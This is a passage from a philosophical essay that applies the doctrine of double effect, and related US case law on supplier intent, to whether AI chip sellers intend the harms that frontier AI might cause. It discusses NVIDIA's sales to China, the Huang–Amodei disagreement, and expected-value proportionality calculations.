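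The seller needs both demand and orders, because demand leads to orders and orders bring in revenue. It is less clear whether the seller needs the training run. If B paid for its accelerators and the building burned down the next day, the seller would still have its money. For that one sale, the seller needed B to want a training run, but not to complete one.

However, few chip companies plan for only one sale. NVIDIA's remark to investors about frontier labs "scaling in parallel" referred to demand it expected to continue. B will buy more chips only if it can use the ones it has and the results keep its own customers and investors interested. A seller that counts on B's future orders therefore needs the training run to happen and the model to be better than the last one.

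The seller doesn't need the catastrophe, because it loses nothing if none happens, and a large enough one would destroy its business along with many others. Customers A and C give the same result at this last link but differ at earlier ones.

| Does the seller's plan need... | A, the small buyer | B, the frontier developer | C, the buyer in a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| the order? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
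| a training run? | No | Yes, for repeat orders | Only if C's future orders depend on one |
| a more capable model? | No | Yes, for repeat orders | Only if C's future orders depend on one |
| military use? | No | No | Only if civilian work can't explain the orders |
| a catastrophe? | No | No | No |

With A, almost any use will do. The chips could sit in a cupboard and this sale would still have succeeded.

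Whether the seller intends military use of the chips it sells to C depends on where C's demand comes from. If C has enough civilian work to explain its orders, possible use by the armed forces is like the terrorists' use of encrypted phones, because losing those sales would hardly affect the seller. But if the seller knows that C's orders make commercial sense only because the armed forces will use the chips, its plan for further sales depends on the military use, and it intends that use much as the payday lender intends the cycle of debt. A seller could check which case applies by asking how many chips C would buy if diversion to the armed forces were impossible. Even if the seller intends the military use, it does not follow that it intends a war.

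B raises a more awkward point about the speed of progress, which is the concern of "Pacing the Frontier". If all the developers slowed down to let safety work catch up, they would probably buy fewer chips this year. Some of the seller's revenue therefore depends on a pace that is part of the danger.

Selling AI chips uncomfortably resembles payday lending, but the chip seller doesn't need its customer to be careless. It needs the developer to buy a lot of chips soon, and a developer that bought just as many and used half of them for safety research would be an equally good customer. So the seller can intend large, fast training runs without intending recklessness, at least if training runs can be both fast and careful. If they can't, the seller's position is much weaker, because it then needs the speed that makes them dangerous.

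Even a seller that passes the failure test at the last link still needs to justify the sale. Bennett observes that the tactical bomber prefers a raid that kills civilians to no raid, and that he needs "a pretty good excuse" for this. A chip seller who understands the danger likewise prefers a sale that carries the risk to no sale.

### Does the seller intend the risk?

The relevant harm may be the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe is unlikely, but if the sale adds to the danger at all, the seller certainly exposes people to that added risk. So the seller might intend to impose the risk, even though it doesn't intend a catastrophe.

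In a related argument, McIntyre holds that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to impose a risk of death on the patient. Defenders of double effect often say that the surgeon foresees but does not intend the patient's death, and she agrees that the death is not intended. But the patient would certainly die without the operation, and the surgeon operates because this replaces certain death with a lower risk. McIntyre therefore considers imposing the lower risk to be the surgeon's means of saving the patient. She says the same about a parent who throws a child from a burning building.

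The failure test seems to give a different answer. If the operation were perfectly safe, the surgeon's plan would not fail. The plan requires the operation to be less dangerous than not operating. McIntyre is right that the surgeon deliberately does something dangerous to the patient, but it doesn't follow that the danger itself helps the plan succeed.

Either way, most chip sellers differ from the surgeon because they don't choose a sale for its level of risk and would be glad to make the same sale with no risk. A seller comes closer to the surgeon if it defends a sale to C by saying that C would otherwise build its own chips, which would be more dangerous for everyone. It is then choosing a smaller risk to avoid a larger one, and on McIntyre's account it would have to admit that it intends to impose the smaller risk. It would also lack the consent that usually helps justify surgery, because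 nobody has asked the public about the sale.

Monge and Hsieh also use double effect to explain how imposing a risk on other people can be wrong. A banker might make huge bets, keep the winnings and rely on the government to cover any ruinous losses. The bets would not be worth making if the bank had to bear its own losses, so imposing the risk on the public is part of the banker's plan. The banker therefore intends to impose that risk, even without wanting the bank to collapse.

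How far this applies to a chip seller depends on the question we ask. One question is what would happen if the risk disappeared. The banker would earn much less, because the high return depends on the bets being risky. A chip seller would not lose income in this way, because nobody pays extra for the chance that an accelerator will contribute to a catastrophe.

Another test is whether the seller would still make the sale if it had to bear the risk itself. The answer depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that a sale earns $10 billion in profit and that a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. If the sale adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the expected damage is $100 million, and the seller could pay for it and keep $9.9 billion. If the sale adds a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the profit, so the sale makes money only because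 other people would suffer most of the loss.

In the second case, the seller starts to resemble the banker. I hesitate to say that it intends to shift the risk, because it may never have thought about who would bear the loss. But if a seller goes ahead because it has worked out that others would bear the loss, it can't call the shift a side effect.

### The closeness problem

All of these tests depend on how we describe what the agent needs. Bennett used this to challenge the whole distinction. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) reports his argument that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. He can therefore pass the failure test, which would mean that the doctrine's standard example of a wrongdoer doesn't intend any deaths.

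Philippa Foot had already seen this difficulty in her example of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave while the water rises and the people trapped behind him have dynamite. It would be ridiculous for them to say that they intended only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw that he would die. His death is too close to what they intend to count as merely foreseen. But Foot admitted that it is hard to say how close is too close, a difficulty known as the closeness problem. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, explains that it threatens the doctrine because we can describe intentions so finely that hardly anyone needs to intend harm.

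The formal definition has this problem too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley case in which the side track loops back towards the five people, so only the trolley's collision with one man on the loop can save them. The person who pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. They suggest that the single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

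Philosophers have offered several ways to draw the line. In *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, FitzPatrick (2006) distinguishes between intended events that constitute a harm and those that only cause it. Being blown to pieces constitutes the fat man's death, so people who intend to blow him to pieces can't claim that they only foresee his death. If the intended event only causes the harm, the harm may still be a side effect.

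Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue in *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015) that the proposed solutions to the closeness problem, including FitzPatrick's, fall short. One difficulty is that Bennett's bomber can say he only needs people to lie still until the war ends. Blowing them up may constitute killing them, but lying still until the war ends does not constitute being dead. We still have to decide which description of his aim counts, which was the original problem.

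Pruss, in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, replies that the bomber has chosen to make people seem dead by killing them, so he intends their deaths. This is convincing, but Pruss has a harder case. A magnate tells someone to go into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal they see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The killer says they intended only to kill a mammal, and that its being human was irrelevant to the plan.

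Under a looser standard, too many effects can also count as intended. McMahan, in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), describes a person whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas say that the defender may intend only to stop the attacker. If the terror bomber's killing counts as intended because it is so close to what he needs, the defender's killing of the attacker may count as intended too.

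Another response, which Chappell defends in *What have I done?*, is to give up looking for a formula and let our ordinary shared understanding of actions settle what someone intends. A person who knowingly fires a gun at someone's head intends to kill them, whatever they tell themselves. Chappell quotes Anscombe's later complaint that some users of double effect pick a convenient description of what they are doing. Anscombe thought the circumstances "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". This rules out the silliest excuses, but it is less help where people disagree about what a seller is doing, as they do with chips.

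These disputes matter less for a seller who wants B's training run but not its dangers. The explosion kills the fat man immediately and with certainty. A catastrophe would come months or years after the training run, if at all, and only if somebody misused the model or lost control of it. On FitzPatrick's account, the run might cause the catastrophe but does not constitute it. The seller can easily imagine the run without the catastrophe, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reason for using a single variable doesn't apply. On Chappell's view, few people would ordinarily describe selling chips to an AI company as starting a pandemic.

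A model's dangerous *abilities* are much closer to what the seller wants than the harm they could cause. The knowledge of biology that lets a model help design a vaccine may be the same knowledge that lets it help design a pathogen. If so, FitzPatrick's account suggests that a seller who intends the useful ability also intends the dangerous one. Intending only the useful ability would be like wanting a knife that is sharp enough to cut meat but not people. The seller may have to admit that it intends B to have a dangerous model, while still denying that it intends anyone to suffer from it.

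Nelkin and Rickless's criticism leaves no agreed rule for deciding cases like this seller's. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* similarly concludes that the strongest version of the closeness problem remains unsolved. This is a reason not to rely too much on a clever description of the sale, but it hardly shows that the seller intends a catastrophe.

### Quinn's alternative

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the closeness problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. If the agent does involve them in this way, and they are harmed at least partly as a result, Quinn calls this direct agency. Otherwise, the harm comes from indirect agency.

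This resolves the case of Bennett's terror bomber. He needs the civilians to be under his bombs, whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead. The tactical bomber doesn't need the civilians, and his plan would work just as well if they had left town.

Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's definition counts the wrong people as direct agents of harm. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, but Sam is sitting nearby. To get rid of him, Jack makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him. Jack only told a small lie, but under this definition he seems to be a direct agent of Sam's death, because he deliberately involved Sam in something to serve his own purpose and Sam died as a result.

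Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the same aspect of the victim's involvement that was useful to the agent. Jack needed Sam out of the library, but he didn't need him on the road. But then the terror bomber can say that he needed the civilians only to look dead, and that their deaths were incidental. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still needs an account of closeness.

Despite this objection, Quinn's account makes it fairly clear that a chip seller's agency towards the people who would die in an engineered pandemic is indirect. Those people play no part in the seller's plan, and the seller would earn just as much if they lived on another planet. Its agency is still indirect if it wants the training run and even the dangerous ability, because neither requires involving those people in anything.

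The banker, by contrast, does involve taxpayers in the plan, because their guarantee makes the bets worthwhile, and they lose money as a result. A chip seller would do something similar if it counted on the public to bear a loss that would otherwise make the sale unprofitable. It would then be using the public as unpaid insurers, and on Quinn's account they would have a stronger complaint than bystanders have.

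## Does pursuing a risky customer amount to intending the harm?

The tests for intention depend on what a seller's plan needs, not on how hard the seller worked for the sale, and a critic may think this leaves out something important. Anscombe's hired man only keeps pumping, but a chip company may pursue a customer for months, send engineers to help it and buy shares in it. After that effort, it seems odd for the company to call the customer's use of the chips a side effect.

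We can set out the critic's argument in four steps:

1. The seller knows that this customer's use of the chips is dangerous.
2. The seller works to win the customer's orders and to make them larger.
3. The seller gains more as the dangerous use grows.
4. So the seller can no longer say that it merely foresees that use.

Step 1 is false for customer A, the small buyer. It is true for B, the frontier developer, if "dangerous" means that the use carries a risk, because B has said that its use does. But the seller doesn't know that B's training run will harm anyone. In the case of C, the buyer in a rival state, the seller may know only that chips sometimes reach that state's armed forces.

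Step 2 depends on what the seller has done. For step 3 to hold, the seller's gain must depend on the danger and not just correlate with it. A payday lender's profits, for example, depend on the cycle of debt.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is about the training run, not a catastrophe. A seller that counts on B's repeat orders already intends the training run under the failure test. The critic still has to show that pursuing the customer makes the later harm part of the seller's plan.

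### Acting because customers are racing

Frontier developers buy chips partly because their rivals do, so a chip seller's sales grow when its customers race one another. The philosopher Frances Kamm has proposed a "doctrine of triple effect", which distinguishes acting *because* an effect will occur from acting *in order to* make it occur (Liao 2008, *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*). By this distinction, a seller could arguably count on the race without intending it.

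In Kamm's example, the hosts of a party want to have fun, but they know that the guests will leave a mess, and they would not give the party if they had to clean up alone. They also foresee that the guests will feel indebted and will help. So they give the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Their primary reason is to have fun, and the guests' feeling of debt only removes an obstacle to giving the party.

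The party would not happen without the guests' sense of debt, so the failure test seems to imply that the hosts intend the guests to feel indebted. Kamm concludes that the test is inadequate.

A chip seller can be in a similar position. It has to commit to buying components long before it sells the finished chips. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put NVIDIA's commitments of this kind at almost $100 billion. Suppose a company wants to expand production to supply B, but the expansion will be profitable only if other developers keep buying too. The company goes ahead because it foresees that B's rivals will order more chips to keep up in the race with B. Its primary reason is the income from B's order, and the race removes the fear of unsold stock. On Kamm's account, the company acts because the race will continue, but need not intend it to.

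Kamm takes three signs of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend a result look for ways to bring it about, try another way if the first fails, and avoid plans that would prevent it. She applies these signs to the trolley case where the side track loops back towards the five people. Someone who diverts the trolley because it will hit the one man on the loop need not be willing to give it an extra push if it would otherwise jump over him. They could even divert the trolley and then try to pull the man out of the way.

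These signs help us judge a seller. A salesman who tells B that its closest rival has just doubled its order is giving the race an extra push. So is a company that campaigns against a joint slowdown because it wants its customers to keep racing. But a company that profits from the race might still support an agreement to end it, knowing it would lose sales. That would be like trying to rescue the man on the track, and it would be good evidence that the company doesn't intend the race.

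The signs work better for showing intention than for ruling it out. Liao imagines that your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray at a party, and you notice that it contains nuts he is deathly allergic to. If you pass the tray so that he will die, you intend his death, even if you had no plan to kill him and won't try again if he doesn't eat them. A seller that only answers the telephone could likewise intend harm, if harm were its reason for filling the order.

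Liao also objects that Kamm divides the agent's aims artificially. She has to say that the person at the switch wants to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front, and that the danger from behind is a separate problem, when surely the person just wants the five not to be hit. A seller's aims raise the same difficulty. If the company only wants to fill this year's orders, the race removes an obstacle. If it wants its business to keep doubling, the race may be how it expects this to happen, so it looks much more like a means. Huang told Patel that he spends a lot of his time persuading suppliers of how large the industry will become, which fits the longer aim better, though steady growth without a race would serve that aim just as well.

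It is also unclear how much the distinction excuses. In another of Liao's examples, you invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant because you expect him to insist on paying. You want a pleasant evening, not his money, but you are still taking advantage of him. Similarly, a company that makes its money from a dangerous race and does nothing to calm it could deserve criticism even if it does not intend the race.

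### Morphine by post

American courts have long had to decide when a merchant who knows about a customer's crime also intends to help with it. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court inferred this intent largely from how the merchant had pursued the sales.

Direct Sales was a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, New York. One of its customers, John Tate, was a doctor in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a community of about 2,000 people. He ordered various medicines at first, but by the end almost nothing except morphine. The average American doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 tablets of twice that strength. In the second half of 1939 he received enough for 400 average doses a day, and one day's supply would have lasted an ordinary doctor a year. Tate sold the drug to addicts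 and dealers.

In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that doctors convicted of drug offences were buying from it. Doctors could order narcotics from more than 1,350 wholesalers, yet about 27% of the 204 convicted doctors were customers of this one. The Bureau also explained how little morphine an average doctor would order, and asked the company to stop listing it in lots of 5,000 tablets. The company agreed, but kept offering lots of 500 and 1,000, while many competitors listed no more than 100.

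The company also offered a 50% discount on narcotics. In 1939, Tate ordered 1,000 half-grain tablets and 100 quarter-grain tablets on the same form. The company sent the 1,000 and advised him to reorder the rest on a separate form, with a sticker printed in red suggesting that he plan for future needs and take advantage of the discounts. Three days later he ordered another 1,000. When the Bureau suggested in 1940 that the discounts end, the company abolished them but cut its net price to match.

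Direct Sales argued that it had only made lawful sales, on the official order forms, to a man it knew was breaking the law. The Court agreed that knowing about a crime differs from intending to further it, but held that the evidence here supported inferring intent from knowledge, despite the order forms. It found "informed and interested cooperation, stimulation, instigation". The company also had a "stake in the venture", because it knew that its profits from these sales could come only from encouraging Tate's illegal trade.

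The Court reasoned in part that advertising and discounts can create many new lawful customers for sugar or tobacco, but very few for opiates. Selling morphine at half price did not increase the need for pain relief in Calhoun Falls. Beyond a fairly low limit, anything the company did to sell Tate more could only supply the illegal trade, so its eagerness to sell was good evidence of its intent.

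The same eagerness is much weaker evidence of intent in a chip seller, because promotion can create plenty of harmless demand for accelerators. To resemble Direct Sales, a chip seller would have to keep pushing for larger orders after the customer's harmless needs had been met. This is unlikely with B, which needs chips to serve its paying users as well as to train new models, but it could happen with C.

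The Court also distinguished goods that anyone may buy from restricted ones. A sudden rise in orders might mean nothing for sugar but be conclusive for morphine. A laboratory in Texas can buy accelerators as freely as sugar, but the United States restricts their sale to China. So a seller should be more suspicious of a surprisingly large order from C than of one from an American university. An export licence may make the sale to C lawful, but, like Tate's order forms, it doesn't settle what the seller intends.

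### Sugar, telephones and guns

Three years earlier, in *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled for suppliers of sugar, yeast and cans, some of which reached people running 22 illegal stills near Utica, New York. The Court accepted that some of the suppliers may have known what the goods were for. But this did not show that they knew about the distillers' conspiracy, and people cannot join a conspiracy they know nothing about. One grocer refused to give a distiller credit because "your business is too risky". He seems to have known what his customer did, but he didn't want a share of the risk.

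In *Direct Sales*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a merchant might regularly sell to a buyer it knew was breaking the law without becoming a conspirator, if it did nothing to stimulate the sales.

In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the California Court of Appeal tried to work out a general rule for when a supplier who knows about a customer's crime also intends to further it. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He told the police that he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. The court found that he knew about the crime but that there was too little evidence that he intended to further it. It listed several signs that a supplier has a special interest in a customer's crime, none of which applied to Lauria: inflated prices, a product or service with no lawful use, and far more business than lawful demand could explain.

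An ordinary sale of chips to B shows none of these signs either. Huang told Patel that NVIDIA sets a price and does not raise it when demand goes up, so B would pay no premium for doing something dangerous. The chips have many lawful uses, including training a frontier model.

However, the California Court of Appeal added that knowledge alone might be enough when the crime is very serious. Its example was someone who sells petrol knowing that the buyer is making firebombs for terrorism. This is puzzling as an account of what the seller wants, because a seller who wants only the price of the petrol wants the same thing whether the buyer is planning a massacre or a minor offence. The court seems to have decided how far suppliers must go to keep away from serious crime, and expressed the answer as a finding about intent. Under double effect, the seriousness of the harm is relevant to the proportionality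 condition, not to whether the seller intends the harm.

The US Supreme Court has recently been reluctant to hold suppliers liable. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gunmakers of aiding illegal sales that armed its drug cartels. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because failing to stop dealers from supplying traffickers does not amount to actively helping them. Mexico noted that some guns had Spanish names and designs that the cartels liked, but the Court replied that law-abiding buyers might like them too.

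*Cox v. Sony*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2026, concerned an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that this knowledge was not enough to make Cox liable. The music companies had to show that Cox intended the piracy, which required proof that Cox had encouraged it or tailored its service to it.

In *Cisco v. Doe*, members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement alleged that Cisco had designed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese authorities find and torture them. The U.S. Supreme Court held in June 2026 that neither the Alien Tort Statute nor the Torture Victim Protection Act allows a claim for aiding and abetting. The ruling was about who can sue under these laws and did not approve of Cisco's alleged conduct.

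A seller could therefore escape liability and still have acted wrongly. Congress may have protected the seller's industry from lawsuits, as it has protected gunmakers, or the victims may have no statute to sue under. Courts also have reasons for caution that don't apply to moral judgement. In *Direct Sales*, the U.S. Supreme Court wanted clear evidence of knowledge because conspiracy charges can otherwise become a dragnet. The law can also be stricter than morality. Exporting a restricted chip without a licence is illegal even if the buyer is a hospital.

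### How chip sellers pursue their customers

Chip companies now invest in the businesses that buy from them. According to reports that Patel cites, NVIDIA had put up to $30 billion into OpenAI and $10 billion into Anthropic by April 2026. Huang said he had assumed such companies could raise money from venture capitalists, and had not understood that they needed enormous investments from their suppliers. Google and Amazon had understood this and invested in Anthropic, which used their chips in return. Huang said he would not repeat his mistake.

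His other reasons included that he thought the world needed OpenAI. He also said that NVIDIA tries to invest in all the leading model makers because picking winners is not its job. The policy is modest in one respect, since he remembers that nobody would have picked NVIDIA when it was young. But investing in all of them also keeps more of them competing.

In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, in stages that depend partly on how many chips OpenAI buys. This reward for buying more is closer to the morphine wholesaler's quantity discount than an ordinary investment is, although the extra chips have many harmless uses.

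Sellers also help customers use what they buy. Huang described the number of engineers NVIDIA assigns to AI laboratories as "insane", and told Patel that they often make a model run two or three times as fast by improving the laboratories' software. In November 2025, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026*. As part of that partnership, NVIDIA and Anthropic agreed to work together on adapting Anthropic's models to NVIDIA's chips and designing future NVIDIA chips to suit Anthropic's needs.

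To sell its advanced chips in China, NVIDIA has had to seek the US government's permission as well as find customers. Fortune (2025) reported that when the United States restricted the company's best chips in 2022, it designed a processor that met the new limits. By October 2025, Huang was complaining that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to nothing. According to AsiaOne, he lobbied for months before the US government relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026. The new terms included a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

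The Chinese government then restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In November 2026, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, although several large Chinese internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each.

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and NVIDIA appointed Colette Kress as interim chief executive. Five days later, she confirmed that the licensed shipments to China had stopped and said the company's forecasts included no more of them. Board chair Harvey Jones spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

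Kress's statement does not cover every route into China. Liu reported in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* that NVIDIA was preparing small shipments of a chip tailored for Chinese customers, several of whom had already ordered it. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. On 19 November, the United States began to require a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk of diversion. The data-centre rule depends on what the exporter knows, so a company can't avoid it by showing that it never intended to help China.

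### Huang and Amodei on selling to China

Huang's first argument for selling is that China already has enough computing power to build dangerous models. He told Patel that China makes huge numbers of older but adequate chips and has plenty of energy to run them, as well as half the world's AI researchers. He said that Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, needed only "fairly mundane" computing power, which China also has. If he is right, refusing to sell would not prevent Chinese developers from building something similar.

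Huang argued that restricting chip sales to China would push Chinese developers towards the chips of Huawei, NVIDIA's Chinese rival. Chinese developers release many models that anyone can download. If those models ran best on Huawei's hardware, he argued, people in other countries would buy it, and the United States would lose influence over how the world builds AI. Huang also wanted American laboratories to get the newest chips first. To prevent misuse, he favoured talks between American and Chinese researchers about what they should not use AI for.

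Patel replied that computing power has no single threshold and every additional chip helps. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model that hacks, and it can reach a dangerous ability first. If American developers reach it first, they have time to repair vulnerable software. He also doubted that selling chips would tie Chinese developers to NVIDIA, since American laboratories already use several kinds of chip. Huang thought moving a model to other hardware was much harder than Patel implied.

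At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei called selling advanced AI chips to China "a big mistake" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He imagined the seller then bragging that Boeing had made the casings.

The argument behind the insult starts from Amodei's view, reported in Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), that the United States is many years ahead of China in making chips. If so, selling them gives away an advantage that China could not quickly match, a point Huang denies. The joke about Boeing is aimed at Huang's other claim, that the United States gains influence by getting other countries to use its technology. Amodei doubted this, as Analytics India Magazine also reported. The joke makes the point that a North Korean bomb would be just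 as dangerous to Americans if its casing were American.

Both men had money at stake. NVIDIA would earn billions from the sales, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want the chips. But NVIDIA had also agreed to invest in Anthropic, which gave Amodei a reason not to criticize it. We have to judge the arguments on their merits, and the disagreement about how much China can do without American chips is mainly factual.

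Huang called the comparison with nuclear weapons "lunacy", and it is an exaggeration. A nuclear weapon has no civilian use, so someone who sold one to a hostile state could hardly claim to intend a civilian benefit. Patel suggested enriched uranium as a closer comparison, since it can fuel a power station. Huang rejected this too, because the same reasoning could apply to memory chips or electricity. He is right that the reasoning needs a limit, but governments can restrict a useful product without banning it or treating it as a weapon, as they do with morphine.

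Neither man suggested that NVIDIA wants China to attack anyone. Amodei criticised the seller's judgement by calling the sales a mistake. When Patel imagined a Chinese developer using NVIDIA's chips to find the flaws in American software first, Huang answered, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen."

Still, a seller who accepts Huang's argument intends C's training runs, even if C never places another order, because Huang's plan for American influence works only if Chinese developers build their models on NVIDIA's chips. The plan doesn't require C's armed forces to use the models, so military use can remain a side effect.

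### Where pursuit shows intention

A seller can do much more than accept an order, and each kind of effort supports a different inference about what it wants.

| What the seller does | What this usually shows | When it shows that the seller intends a harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an order | It wants the payment | When the harmful use is its reason for selling |
| Markets to the customer | It wants more orders | When only a harmful use could explain the extra orders |
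| Tailors the product | It wants the product to suit this customer | When a feature helps only with the harmful use |
| Finances the customer | It wants the customer to succeed | When its return depends on the harmful use |
| Lobbies for permission | It wants the sale to be legal | When it fights a rule that would stop only harmful sales |

Tailoring a chip to the Chinese market can be mistaken for intending harm. Such a chip suits a group of buyers, most of whom may be doing ordinary work. If the designers made it slower to satisfy export limits, it may also be less dangerous than the chip it replaced. Critics can fairly complain that the company designed the chip to come as close to the limit as possible, but this shows that the company wants to keep the market. Adding a feature that was useful only for guiding missiles would suggest that the company intended the harm.

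A seller that owns shares in B gains when B's next model is good, even if B never buys another chip. The investment therefore makes the training run part of the seller's plan, and engineers who speed up the run are directly helping to carry out that plan. But the seller also loses money on its shares if B causes a disaster, so it has a reason to want B to be careful.

Whether lobbying is evidence of intent depends largely on the rule. A company that asks permission to sell H200s to an internet firm wants the sale, and the firm's ordinary business can explain why. But if a government proposed a check that cost almost nothing, delayed no civilian order and stopped only military buyers, a company that fought it to protect its revenue would be counting on military sales. In either case, a seller that spent months persuading the government to allow a sale can't put all the responsibility on the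 government for allowing it.

The seller can accept all of this and still deny that it intends a catastrophe. Its efforts show that it wants the order, and perhaps the training run, but however hard it pursues the customer, a catastrophe is of no use to it because it would produce no orders for chips. The morphine wholesaler did benefit from the harm, since addiction kept Tate's customers coming back and so produced the next order.

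A company that knows about the danger and still pursues the sale may not care enough about the people at risk, which is a serious criticism. But not caring whether a harm happens is different from aiming at it, and the U.S. Supreme Court listed "indifference" and "lack of concern" among the attitudes that fall short of intent.

The reply rebuts the claim that a seller that pursues a risky customer intends a catastrophe, but the seller may still intend some of the steps between the order and the catastrophe. A seller that funds B's next model and helps train it may intend the model's dangerous abilities, and a seller that presses C to order more than its civilian work can explain intends the military use.

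Pursuit also makes it harder for the seller to claim its help was remote or easy to replace. Huang told Patel that venture capital could not have paid for what OpenAI wanted to do, and that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA's chips, would not exist without NVIDIA's support. If he is right, some of NVIDIA's help was necessary in the sense moralists used when writing about cooperation in wrongdoing. If those customers then do something wrong, NVIDIA needs a stronger reason for having helped them than a shop would need if it filled the same order and never heard from the buyer again.

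## Can the benefits of sales justify a small chance of catastrophe?

A seller that does not intend a catastrophe must still meet the proportionality condition, which requires the good it aims at to be important enough to justify permitting the harm. In the standard cases of double effect, both the good and the harm are fairly definite. The tactical bomber, for example, destroys a factory and kills the people who live next to it. A company that sells accelerators to customer B, the frontier developer, must instead weigh large and likely benefits against a very small chance that billions of people will die.

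### How proportionality differs from a cost-benefit sum

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up each action's good and bad effects, giving less weight to uncertain ones, and choosing the action with the best balance. Proportionality involves a similar comparison, but only after the action has met the doctrine's other conditions.

Cataldo's five considerations show another difference from cost-benefit analysis. Three of them have an obvious place in a cost-benefit sum, namely how bad the harm is, how certain it is and how much it depends on the act. The other two, how close the harm is to the act and how strong the duty is to prevent it, have no obvious place there. The sum would be the same whether the chips led to a pandemic directly or through five other people's decisions.

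Some of these considerations favour a sale to B and others count against it. A catastrophe would be about as bad as a harm can be, but it is unlikely and depends on what B and perhaps others do later. Help from the seller's engineers makes the catastrophe less remote, and on Uniacke's view supplying the chips strengthens the seller's duty to prevent it. The list assigns no weights to the considerations, so the seller still has to use its judgement.

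Traditional moralists held that a merely probable harm weighs less than a certain one. This is true even of enormous harms when we compare the same harm at different probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is far less serious than killing 8 billion people for certain. But it may still be at least as serious as killing one person for certain, because the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Under this rule, a seller has reason to discount an unlikely harm, but not to ignore it.

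### A worked example

The philosopher Thomas Douglas shows how such discounting works in another chapter of the book that Rappert and Selgelid edited. He imagines a scientist who could find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The discovery would have a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. Although the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack, the expected loss of 5,000 lives is greater than the expected benefit of 2,500, so on these figures the scientist should not go ahead.

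We can treat a chip sale in the same way, using invented numbers. Suppose that B buys a million accelerators, that this brings benefits worth 10,000 lives, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The sale breaks even when its added risk is

$$p = \frac{10{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 1.25 \text{ in a million}$$

If the sale raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and the benefits outweigh it. If it raises the risk by 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 80,000 lives, or 0.08 per chip, which is eight times the benefit of 0.01 lives per chip.

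These are averages, and they would be misleading for customer A, the small buyer. Ten chips in a university laboratory do not carry 0.8 expected deaths, because nobody can train a frontier model on ten chips. Most of the danger comes from large numbers of chips working together.

The break-even point also depends on the size of the catastrophe. For a pandemic that killed 10 million people, it would be 1 in 1,000. A seller should add up the expected losses from all the catastrophes it can foresee, since a smaller but more likely one may add more to the total than extinction does.

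### What experts' estimates imply

Nobody can measure whether a sale adds a risk of 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, but experts do estimate the overall chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, sometimes called "p(doom)". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that this became a public topic in September 2026 after a warning from Anthropic.

That month, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

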